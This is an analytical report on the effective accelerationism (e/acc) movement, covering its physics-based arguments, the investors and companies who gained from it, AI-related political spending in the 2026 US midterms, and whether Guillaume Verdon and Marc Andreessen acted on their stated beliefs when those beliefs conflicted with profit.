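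Zhu and Zhu (2026) start from similar premises in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* but argue for limits. They too think that nature favours systems that use more energy, and they reject calls to halt the growth of AI. But they worry that heat from computing could build up faster than the Earth can shed it. On the path they call accelerationist, society puts all the energy that AI saves into more AI and runs close to the most heat the planet can bear, where one unexpected shock could cause a disaster. They would keep total heat from human activity at or below its historical baseline and govern how much of the saved energy goes back into computing. Their curves are illustrations, not measurements, and they make the same leap from what nature does to what people should do, though they arrive at a policy that e/acc would oppose.

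The premise about variety supports laws against monopoly at least as well as it supports leaving companies alone. In the example of the plants, the stronger type gradually takes over and the variance shrinks towards zero. Variety shrinks in a similar way in a market when one company outgrows its rivals or buys them. Suppose ten AI laboratories each try a different approach, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding a much safer design. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they merge and follow a single approach, the chance falls to 10%. A government that blocked the merger would preserve variety by restricting what the companies can do.

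Laws can vary too. In a side note, the founders welcome an "archipelago" of new states with different systems of government, which would compete for members and money. By that reasoning, people should learn more about what works if some countries regulate AI strictly and others hardly at all than if no country regulates it.

### Hayek without thermodynamics

The best argument in the notes doesn't depend on physics. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. A shopkeeper knows what her customers want this week, and a mechanic knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge reaches a central planner too late or not at all. Prices let people adjust to what others know. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without having to know why.

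The founders make a similar case. They argue that information decays as it travels up a hierarchy, that officials have to work with simple models, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below. Even complete surveillance would not be enough, they add, because no one can understand so complex a system well enough to control it. This is a serious reason to be wary of detailed rules for a new technology. If officials had listed the permitted uses of language models in 2022, they would probably have left out some valuable ones and missed some of the dangers.

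Hayek's argument is much stronger against central planning than against regulation in general. Prices leave out costs that fall on strangers, such as the risk they bear when a company skips a safety test. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government can ban certain poisons or limit working hours without harming competition. The liability that Verdon favours is also a rule, and it makes good use of dispersed knowledge because it lets the company that knows the product decide how to make it safe.

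Verdon told Fridman that nobody can properly estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, because society is too chaotic. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically". If chaos rules out the pessimists' forecast, it also rules out his, unless physics makes growth an exception, and England's work, with all its conditions, does not show that it does.

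### What a weak derivation shows about motive

The founders' policy depends mainly on a belief in markets that they could have defended without any physics, as Andreessen did in his manifesto by appealing to Hayek. This supports the charge that the physics is decorative. It also fits bayeslord's remark that the founders had put a label on beliefs many people already held.

But a weak derivation is poor evidence of a commercial motive. People who believe something because of their temperament, or after years of frustration in a large bureaucracy, often look for a grand theory to support it afterwards. Herbert Spencer drew similar lessons from evolution in the nineteenth century. Verdon had studied black holes and quantum computers, so he would probably have turned to physics whether or not he had anything to sell. He was still explaining it in 2026, when about 23 minutes of his interview with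 Hsu covered e/acc's "physics framework". He would have had little reason to spend so long on the physics if he saw it only as marketing, although a physicist may also enjoy explaining it for its own sake.

How the founders filled the gaps in their argument is better evidence. Where their premises allowed either a state energy programme or a free market, they chose the market. They worried about regulators suppressing variety but did not propose laws to stop companies from doing the same. This suggests that they settled on the policy before working out the derivation. It does not show why, because a libertarian with no investments would have made the same choices as a company founder protecting his shares.

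## Who gained from its spread

The founders probably settled on free markets before they worked out the physics, but mostly other people spread the label, and some of them did well in the years that followed. The fact that they gained while e/acc was spreading doesn't show that it helped them, or that they would not have gained without it. E/acc began a few months before the boom in AI investment, which brought money to a great many people who had never heard of the movement. The label may have helped some of those who spread it a little, but they would probably have gained from the boom anyway.

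### Verdon's chip company

Guillaume Verdon's start-up, Extropic, has the closest connection to e/acc. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress random fluctuations in its transistors, so that each bit is reliably a 0 or a 1. Extropic designs chips that instead use the fluctuations to draw random samples from a chosen set of probabilities, an operation that generative AI relies on constantly.

In 2023 Extropic, a chip company, raised $14.1 million in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment. The individual investors included Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, and Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at a16z. Tan had publicly adopted the e/acc label by September of that year, before the public knew that the movement's leader owned Extropic.

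The Jezos persona could plausibly have helped Verdon. A physicist with an unfamiliar kind of chip and no product to sell has trouble getting attention, and Jezos had an audience that included many engineers and investors. But most of that audience did not know who he was until December 2023. Before then, the persona could have attracted investors and recruits to Verdon only if he had told them or they had guessed. It may also have put off some engineers who worried about AI. The best evidence would be early investors' and employees' accounts of when they learned that Verdon was Jezos and whether it mattered to them.

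A comparison with similar companies better shows whether Extropic needed e/acc. Normal Computing, founded in 2022 by former engineers and scientists from Google and Palantir, has also made a prototype "thermodynamic" chip that exploits randomness to save energy, but it has no political movement attached to it. *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company raised $50 million in March 2026 from investors including the venture arm of the memory-chip maker Micron and a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. That round was more than three times the size of Extropic's seed round.

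The companies differ in other ways. Normal also sells software for designing chips, and its chief executive told Goldman that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies use it. Investors could therefore back a business with customers, and they invested three years later, when AI companies were raising much larger sums. The comparison shows that a company could raise money for this kind of chip without an ideology, but not how much Extropic would have raised without one.

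Unconventional AI is a third company looking for an alternative to existing AI chips. Naveen Rao, who used to run Intel's AI business, leads it, and in January 2026 it raised a $475 million seed round, more than thirty times the size of Extropic's. Marc Andreessen had called Beff Jezos a patron saint, but his firm, a16z, co-led this round for one of Verdon's competitors. In choosing a chip company to back, the firm apparently valued an experienced founder more than a shared philosophy.

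Extropic's largest possible gain is from the government. On 29 July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million, over five times the seed round. The money would help the company connect its first production chips into large clusters and have a later version made in an American factory. The letter is non-binding, and any payment depends on a final agreement and on the company meeting technical milestones, so Extropic gained publicity and a good prospect of funding that day.

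Parts of the announcement echo e/acc thinking, though it does not mention the movement. Verdon describes the present as an era of "exponential acceleration". Extropic proposes to measure a nation's strength by its "total intelligence production", meaning the power it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This is close to the founders' picture of civilisation as a system that captures and uses energy. Almost any American chip company could make the rest of the case, which is about domestic factories, lower electricity use and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, referred to that day's "investments" in the plural, which suggests that Extropic was one of several recipients.

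Verdon's fame may have helped him get a meeting. To show that his fame did more, a critic would need the department's reasons for choosing Extropic, and ideally the names of similar companies it turned down.

### Andreessen Horowitz and its reputation

The gains at a16z are much larger and harder to trace. In January 2026 the firm announced it had raised more than $15 billion for new funds. If investors pay a typical fee of 2%, the managers will collect about $300 million a year before any of the companies they fund succeeds. The firm has broad AI holdings, including shares in OpenAI. In December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open models.

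Andreessen Horowitz was using publicity to attract founders long before e/acc. In his 2014 book *The Hard Thing About Hard Things*, Ben Horowitz explained that most venture firms avoided publicity when he and Andreessen started in 2009, and that they decided to market theirs. Their model was a Hollywood agency that had attracted stars by offering them a network of specialists and contacts. The firm has since built its own podcasts and other media, and in 2025 it bought Turpentine, a podcast network for people in technology.

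"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" was an inexpensive way to please founders, so it fits this strategy well. This is fairly good evidence that a16z benefits from essays of this kind and that its partners know it, but weaker evidence about e/acc in particular. Andreessen's earlier essays had already made him famous among founders, so a founder who admired him in 2024 had many reasons besides the manifesto.

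The firm also didn't need e/acc to raise so much money. Lightspeed, which co-led the investment in Unconventional AI, raised about $9 billion in December 2025 without an equally famous manifesto. Pension schemes and endowments wanted a share of the AI boom and gave money to firms that seemed able to provide it. By Nadia Asparouhova's estimate, the e/acc label had probably peaked in 2024, well before either firm announced its new funds.

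The label might still have won a16z a few founders who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A fund's returns depend on a few great successes, so even a small effect could be worth a great deal. A researcher could test this by asking founders who had offers from several firms why they chose the one they did. The survey would also have to include founders who turned a16z down, because its politics may have put some of them off.

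### Which investors gain from which rules

The businesses grouped under "capital" want different things from the government. A small start-up mainly wants to avoid fixed compliance costs. A developer of open models wants to avoid responsibility for what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. A large laboratory that sells access to a private model can monitor its users, so it has less to fear from a rule imposing that responsibility, and might gain if the rule drove out free competitors. Chip makers can sell to whoever wins, and they care more about export restrictions and how many data centres their customers can build.

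Verdon says that energy is the "binding constraint" on AI, and his company, Extropic, sells a way to use less of it. If local opposition makes data centres and power stations harder to build, the laboratories lose, but a chip that does more work per watt becomes more valuable. Cheap and abundant electricity, which e/acc adherents also want, would weaken one of the main reasons to buy Extropic's product.

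Even the large laboratories disagree about regulation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation. Anthropic has given money to the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations aligned with Anthropic's rather than Brockman's. Technology employees often own shares in their company, so if financial interest alone determined views on regulation, Brockman and his staff should have agreed more closely.

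The two camps are also closer than their campaigns suggest. An article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, reports that both networks accept some safeguards and agree on issues such as protecting children online. They differ most on whether a federal standard should override state AI laws (pre-emption), but even there they are not complete opposites. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that a non-profit on the other side, which Anthropic has funded, opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". That position leaves room for a federal law strict enough to replace them.

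A single rulebook would save both start-ups and large laboratories from following fifty different laws, so both can support it, but they would probably disagree about what it should contain. E/acc does little to resolve that disagreement, because general enthusiasm for speed doesn't settle who should be liable for an open model or which companies should have to test their models. An investor like a16z, with shares in both OpenAI and Mistral, has interests on both sides.

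### The record of deregulation

Several decisions since 2024 gave accelerationists at least part of what they wanted. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the White House proposed that Congress bar the states from making any rules about how companies develop AI.

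Some of these gains have proved partial or temporary. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower safety law, SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then put pressure on individual states. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how officials pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, campaigned for the state senate against the technology industry's political money, and won.

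The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections made pre-emption even less likely. Rijo concludes that Republicans will be unable to override state laws for at least two years, and expects those laws to survive and probably multiply. Trump keeps his veto, so the Democrats cannot write federal rules on their own either. The order to sue states does not depend on Congress, but the administration no longer treats AI risk only as an excuse for regulation. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report in October 2026 on the dangers of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

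The strongest evidence that e/acc influenced any of this is that people who shared its outlook had access to power. Sriram Krishnan left a16z to advise the White House on AI. Jim O'Neill, who had used the e/acc label, became deputy health secretary, though that job gave him little say over AI. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has criticised "AI doomers", a term e/acc adherents also use. Leading the Future expected to agree with Sacks on most issues, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). This doesn't show that the movement gave these people their outlook or their access, since investors who help a candidate often end up advising him.

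In December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. Republicans had long favoured lighter regulation of business, and so did many companies that never used the e/acc label. Ordinary political donations could also be enough to explain some decisions, without any influence from e/acc. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) describes an investigation by The Lever, a news site, which connected technology leaders' donations to the loss of a regulation. The site summarised this as "money in, regulations out", but donations that come before a decision do not prove that they bought it.

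E/acc may still have helped by making deregulation respectable among engineers and young officials, who then did the detailed work, though this would leave few traces in public records. Speeches, drafts or memoirs that repeat the movement's own arguments would be better evidence of this than a general preference for speed, which officials could have picked up almost anywhere. Arguing for lighter rules in order to compete with China, for instance, has no particular connection to e/acc.

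It is also unclear whether the movement's political allies did it much good. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that effective accelerationists badly damaged their own cause. If that is right, some of them supported a government that cost them money, which is common in political bets but would be odd for a successful marketing campaign.

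### Two networks of political committees

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

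Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, Public First Action, and barred it from spending the money on elections. The non-profit does not disclose its donors, but it says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

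The most direct link between e/acc and political spending is the super PAC Leading the Future. Two of its donors, Andreessen and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, have a documented liking for e/acc. Lonsdale called it "a cohesive framework" when he interviewed Verdon. The committee also took a side in the quarrel that gave e/acc its name. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) described one of the committee's purposes as ending the industry's philosophical debate about whether AI might overpower humanity.

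Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had helped to fund (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and large sums against other candidates it considered hostile. A super PAC like this can succeed without changing anyone's mind about its industry, because legislators who see a colleague lose may decide that supporting a bill the industry opposes is not worth the risk. Investors had already used this method to protect cryptocurrency without e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics, which is a good reason to think they would have tried it for AI even if e/acc had never existed.

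Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal election records, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

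Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate, and a critic quoted by Axios took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The attacks had both hurt Bores and brought him support. Piper thinks the method worked for cryptocurrency because few voters cared about it, and failed for AI because many do.

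Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favoured AI safety were becoming a major source of funds. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were almost certain to win. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the primary decides who goes to Congress in a safe seat, and each advertisement counts for more in a primary because fewer people vote.

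### Separating AI money from crypto money

The best-known figure for the November results combines two industries, cryptocurrency and AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner by the next morning. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine of them, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Over the whole election, AI committees spent about $79 million and cryptocurrency committees about $170 million.

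White's figures for the nine defeats make it possible to separate the two industries roughly.

| Race | AI money behind the loser | Crypto money behind the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | none listed | over $64 million |
| South Carolina Senate | nearly $4.1 million | none listed |
| Wisconsin District 1 | none listed | $1.9 million |
| Michigan Senate | just over $1 million | $810,000 |
| Texas Senate | none listed | $1.4 million |
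| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 | over $200,000 |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | none listed |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | none listed |

The rows add up to about $7 million of AI money and $69 million of cryptocurrency money. Together, that is slightly more than White's total, probably because some rows include spending in primaries. AI money was only about a tenth of what the two industries lost in these races. Most of the rest was spent on one cryptocurrency campaign, the failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

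Not all the AI money came from accelerationists. The $960,000 in Alabama came from Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, and about $2 million elsewhere came from a conservative group called the Alliance for a Better Future. Leading the Future's serious loss was in South Carolina, where committees linked to it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending there at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

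Democrats also did very well everywhere that night, and most of the Republicans in close races who had support from either AI network lost. Of the two White lists as backed by Public First in their primaries, Rhett Marques lost in Alabama and Senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat in Nebraska. A Republican who lost Kansas or Iowa that night probably did not lose because of an AI committee, and a Democrat with the same committee's support might have won. The results show that the money could not overcome a strong national swing, but they show less about what it could do in an ordinary year.

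Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though this leaves out its own expensive defeat in New York. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, replied that the total included 74 candidates who were always likely to win, and that in competitive races its candidates had won ten of 18. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics, much of it supplied by his own company's president, was clearly not working.

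Leading the Future's support for candidates who would have won anyway could still earn it some influence over the next Congress, because those candidates may remember who helped them. It also finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. But it has achieved little so far on its central demand. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, identified a single national framework as the one thing the industry's committees consistently wanted, and the new Congress is less likely than the old one to pass a framework that overrides the states.

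### How far the brand travelled

The committees' advertising suggests that they did not expect accelerationism to appeal to voters. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on showing an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, who won his primary. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative" and said he supported investment in technology to "defeat China", but it did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future did promote AI, but it also warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit. Both groups relied on voters' existing party loyalty.

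Public opinion on data centres helps to explain this caution. On election day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an article by two campaigners for the magazine In These Times, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters named data centres as a key issue in choosing a member of Congress. The campaigners' own organisation surveyed voters in north-eastern Pennsylvania and found that more than 77% were worried about the growth of data centres, especially because of electricity bills. The national poll and the ballot measures are better evidence, because the organisation knocks on doors to campaign against technology companies.

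These figures don't measure opinion about e/acc itself. Someone can vote against a data centre because of noise or the price of electricity and still want AI to cure diseases quickly. But e/acc adherents want more computing and more energy, which require buildings and power lines where people live. If the movement had persuaded much of the public that rapid growth was worth these drawbacks, it should have won more than one of 41 votes.

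The word has lasted better among journalists. Chow's (2026) Time article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* describes well-funded "pro-acceleration groups" that struggled to turn their spending into victories, and Hashim and Irwin also call Leading the Future's side "accelerationist". Few of the donors in these accounts have put "e/acc" next to their names. Within the industry, the label helped investors and engineers identify people they might like to work with. Outside it, the closest thing to a successful AI slogan in the 2026 campaign was probably "Data Center Darline".

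## How its leading figures act when belief and profit diverge

We can't tell what the winners believed from a record of who gained, but their conduct gives some evidence. Suppose the owner of a vegetarian restaurant says that eating meat is wrong. We would believe her more readily if she had given up meat years before she opened the restaurant, had lost money or friends over her view, and avoided meat when no customers were watching. The best evidence would be what she did when her principles and her income conflicted. If she refused a steakhouse's offer of twice what her lease was worth, she probably meant what she said.

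None of these tests is conclusive. People sometimes change their minds late but sincerely, and a person can make a sacrifice expecting to profit from it later. The owner might refuse the steakhouse because the story would bring in customers. A sacrifice is therefore good evidence of belief only if the person could not expect to earn back what they gave up.

An "e/acc" tag in a profile, which costs nothing to add or remove, tells us almost nothing by this standard.

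### Verdon and his alter ego

The timing does little to show whether Guillaume Verdon's ideology led to his company or the reverse. He announced e/acc as Beff Jezos in May 2022 and co-founded Extropic in June, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Extropic gets US$75M from U.S. government for more efficient chips*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon traced both to a change of mind near the end of his time at Google's parent company. After about eight years in quantum computing, he had decided that thermodynamics was the physics that mattered most in daily life. He wanted to build computers based on it, and he began applying the same ideas to society and the economy. In this account neither came first, but he gave it about eighteen months after co-founding Extropic, which had given him a stake in the answer.

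He told Fridman that he quit his job, sold his car, gave up his apartment, moved back in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of processors. This is good evidence that he believed in his chip. It is weaker evidence that he believed AI should have few rules, because founders of all political views take such risks, and they profit from their shares if the company succeeds.

Because Verdon posted as Jezos, e/acc brought Extropic no open publicity until December 2023, when Forbes identified him by matching details Jezos had revealed with public facts about Verdon. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reported that a forensic expert had also compared recordings of the two voices and found a match with Verdon almost three million times more likely than a match with anyone else. Verdon told Fridman that the reporters contacted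 his investors and that the exposure forced him to announce the company earlier than he had planned. If he had built the persona to advertise Extropic, he would probably have chosen when to reveal it himself.

The secrecy was only partial. As Jezos, Verdon had hinted at what he was building and joked that people would try to ban it if they knew. According to Best of AI's automated summary of the Forbes report, he had used the persona to attract staff, investors and partners. The summary may have turned a milder remark, such as that some recruits had found him through the account, into a deliberate plan. If the summary is accurate, Verdon was using Jezos to advertise the company privately while the public still did not know who Jezos was.

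What Verdon wrote as Jezos also differed from what he said under his own name. Baker-White quoted Jezos as saying that doomers "are instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline". Later the same month, Verdon told Fridman that he would probably support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. He said the best arrangement always lies between centralisation and decentralisation, and that e/acc pushed hard in one direction because he thought the balance had tipped the other way. He said the movement was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two sides would eventually talk and find a good compromise.

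As Jezos, Verdon was therefore asking for more than he wanted, as a negotiator does in an opening bid. He did want faster progress and fewer rules, but not to the extent his posts suggested. He disclosed this gap between his message and his beliefs himself, though, and the reason he gave for it had nothing to do with money.

### An ideology designed to spread

Verdon told Forbes that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". Critics can read this as an admission that he is marketing, since advertisers also start from what will spread. He also said "We're trying to solve culture by engineering" and compared his work to that of an entrepreneur who designs incentives to produce the behaviour he wants.

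A more charitable reading is that Verdon was describing how to deliver a message he already believed, since wanting a message to be memorable doesn't imply doubting it. He told Fridman that pessimism about technology had been spreading in 2021 and 2022 because algorithms amplified it, and that he wanted to compete with it on the same terms.

He also called optimism and pessimism "hyperstitious", meaning that holding either belief makes it more likely to come true. In his theory, if enough engineers expect a better future, they will work to build it, so an optimist who keeps quiet is failing to act on his own beliefs.

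The theory also gives a sincere person a reason to be careless about evidence. If believing that AI will go well helps to make it go well, spreading the belief before anyone knows whether it is true may seem right. Confidence might help a football team win, but it does not remove a hidden fault in a machine. The remark to Forbes shows that Verdon designed e/acc to spread. That is consistent with both marketing and sincere belief, although someone interested only in marketing would probably have left out the post-humanism.

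### Public money for a private chip

Extropic's letter of intent with the US Commerce Department, which it announced in July 2026, is a better test because doctrine and profit conflicted. In 2023 Verdon told Fridman that he preferred capitalism to giving money to the government and "letting them figure out how to allocate it". He had also wanted to keep AI and the state apart. In the announcement, he said Extropic was proud to partner with the Trump administration. The company argued that Silicon Valley grew out of public-private partnerships and that the American chip industry developed with the government as "first customer and first investor".

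Federal programmes were the first large buyers of integrated circuits. That history supports industrial policy, in which officials decide which technologies deserve public money, but e/acc's founders argued that people at the top of a hierarchy know too little to make such decisions well.

Verdon accepted the money and his company praised the programme, so he cannot convincingly be defended on the grounds that people may take a benefit they think should not exist. A voter who wants to abolish a tax deduction can claim it in the meantime without hypocrisy, and a rival might have taken the money if Verdon had refused it. This defence would be convincing if he had criticised the programme while accepting its money.

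A better defence comes from William Nordhaus's estimate, which Andreessen cited when he called innovation philanthropic. If innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, private investors will fund too little research, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Many economists support public funding of research for this reason. An accelerationist who cares more about speed than about free markets could accept a subsidy on the same grounds, but he would have to admit that officials sometimes improve on the market. Verdon made no such exception in 2023, when he said that successful investors allocate money better than politicians.

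Even if the money never arrives, the letter shows what Verdon was willing to accept. It is the strongest evidence that his free-market principles do not govern his business decisions, but weaker evidence that he never held them. Few founders turn down money on principle, and he may think a working chip would do more for civilisation than sticking to those principles would.

### Andreessen's essays and his firm's holdings

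Marc Andreessen co-founded the web browser company Netscape in his early twenties and has owned shares in technology companies for almost his whole adult life. We can compare his three best-known essays with what his firm owned when he wrote them, but not with views he held before he had a stake.

In "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011), Marc Andreessen argued that software companies would take over large parts of the economy and that the stock market undervalued them. His opinion closely matched his financial interest, and he disclosed this in a note below the essay, which said that his venture firm, a16z, had invested in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter, Zynga and Foursquare.

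"It's Time to Build", Andreessen's April 2020 essay, is the best evidence that he held one of his public beliefs before he had a large financial interest in it. In it, he complained that America could not produce enough masks, ventilators, housing or factories. His firm was then best known for software, although it had stakes in a few hardware companies, such as the drone maker Skydio. It did not launch American Dynamism, its practice for investing in defence, manufacturing and similar industries, until 2022.

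The 2020 essay was also friendlier to government. In it, Andreessen challenged the left to show that the public sector could build better hospitals, schools and housing. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he published in October 2023, listed "statism" as an enemy. Between the two, a16z had raised a $4.5 billion cryptocurrency fund, and the financial regulator had sued Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange the firm had invested in. His hostility to government grew as government became more expensive for him. Self-interest would explain this, but so would experience, since people may learn something about regulators when they first deal with them.

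Andreessen had called for more building, but he opposed new housing that he expected to lower the value of his own home. In August 2022 Jerusalem Demsas reported in The Atlantic that he and his wife had objected to a plan to allow apartment buildings in Atherton, the rich California town where they had a home. Their letter warned that the plan would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". In the same month, a16z announced a large investment in Flow, a company that rents out apartments. The letter does not prove that his 2020 essay was a pose, since plenty of people sincerely want more housing but don't want it next door.

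The manifesto again aligned closely with the firm's interests. Earlier in 2023, a16z had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI and bought shares in OpenAI. 404 Media thought Andreessen was "clearly publishing his opinion now because of the emerging battle lines" over AI. Two weeks after the manifesto appeared, Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI safety. The timing suggests that Andreessen wanted to influence policy, but a sincere campaigner would want that too.

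One of Andreessen's positions might have cost his firm, a16z, money. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Licensing could have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals and made a16z's shares in it more valuable. A few weeks later, Andreessen attacked chief executives who wanted the government to shield them from competition, a position that went against OpenAI's apparent interest. But a16z also owned many small companies that licensing would have hurt, and only the firm knows which effect would have been larger. The case would be clearer if he had opposed a rule that would have made the whole fund richer.

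### The endorsement of Donald Trump

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and openly gave business reasons. Hetzner (2024) quoted them in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* as saying that the future of their business was "literally at stake". After the election, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the Biden administration had practised a "soft totalitarianism". Hetzner (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is split in half* that he believed the administration had tried to control firms like his.

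Raines, in *Silicon Valley bigwigs like Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk have 100 million*, suggested that tax may have been the final straw. Biden had proposed a minimum tax of 25% on the income of people worth more than $100 million, including gains on shares they had not sold. A founder whose shares rose in value from $200 million to $300 million could have owed up to $25 million without receiving any cash. He could have paid over several years, but he might still have had to sell part of the company. The proposal seriously threatened people whose wealth was in start-ups, and it had almost nothing to do with how fast AI should advance.

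The industry's political shift was large. Raines cites figures from Vox showing that residents of the San Francisco Bay Area gave $199 million to Democrats and $22 million to Trump in 2020. Since most of these donors already worked in technology, their occupation alone can't explain why some changed sides. Two possible explanations are the new threats from tax and regulation, and resentment of the industry's critics.

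Andreessen expected Trump to be better for both technology and his firm, so we can learn little from the endorsement about whether he would keep to his beliefs if they lost him money. When the Hoover Institution interviewed him in early 2025, the host said that he had been spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, advising the president-elect and his circle. That was a large commitment for a man whose firm managed more than $40 billion, but influence over a new administration could be worth much more to the firm than his time.

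### What they said about tariffs

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. *Trump's tariffs dash hopes of VC comeback in 2025* (Nolan, 2025) reported that technology companies postponed plans to go public, and that the research firm PitchBook withdrew its optimistic forecast for venture capital. Such delays hurt a fund even if its companies survive. A fund that triples its money in ten years earns about 11.6% a year. If it has to wait until the twelfth year to sell, the same gain is 9.6% a year. The delay also leaves its outside investors with less cash to put into the next fund.

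Andreessen's doctrine was against tariffs too. His patron saints include the economists David Ricardo and Milton Friedman, both well-known defenders of free trade. A believer in free markets or an investor worried about the next few years' returns should have objected, but an investor who wanted to keep his influence over AI policy had a reason to stay quiet. Newsio (2025) reported that executives of the largest technology companies were also mostly silent that week, while the economist Mohamed El-Erian warned that the risk of an American recession had risen to as much as 50%.

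Andreessen discussed tariffs at an economic forum that spring, and his firm published the recording in July. *Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale on Tariffs and Trade* (Andreessen and Lonsdale, 2025) describes him drawing lessons from William McKinley, the president most associated with high tariffs. Lonsdale adds on his own website that Andreessen explained why McKinley later moved to reciprocal tariffs, which a country lowers in exchange for the same from its partners. American manufacturers had grown and needed foreign customers. This history can support either side, since protectionists can cite the years when tariffs sheltered young industries and free traders can cite McKinley's change of mind.

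Andreessen may have had another motive. According to an automated summary of the episode, also titled *Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale on Tariffs and Trade* (2025), he said that robotics might become the biggest industry in history, and that America had to build the machines itself or live among Chinese robots. By then a16z was investing in American manufacturing, and some of those companies could gain from tariffs on Chinese rivals. His interests were no longer those of a software investor, as they had been in 2011, so we can't assume the tariffs were bad for his firm as a whole.

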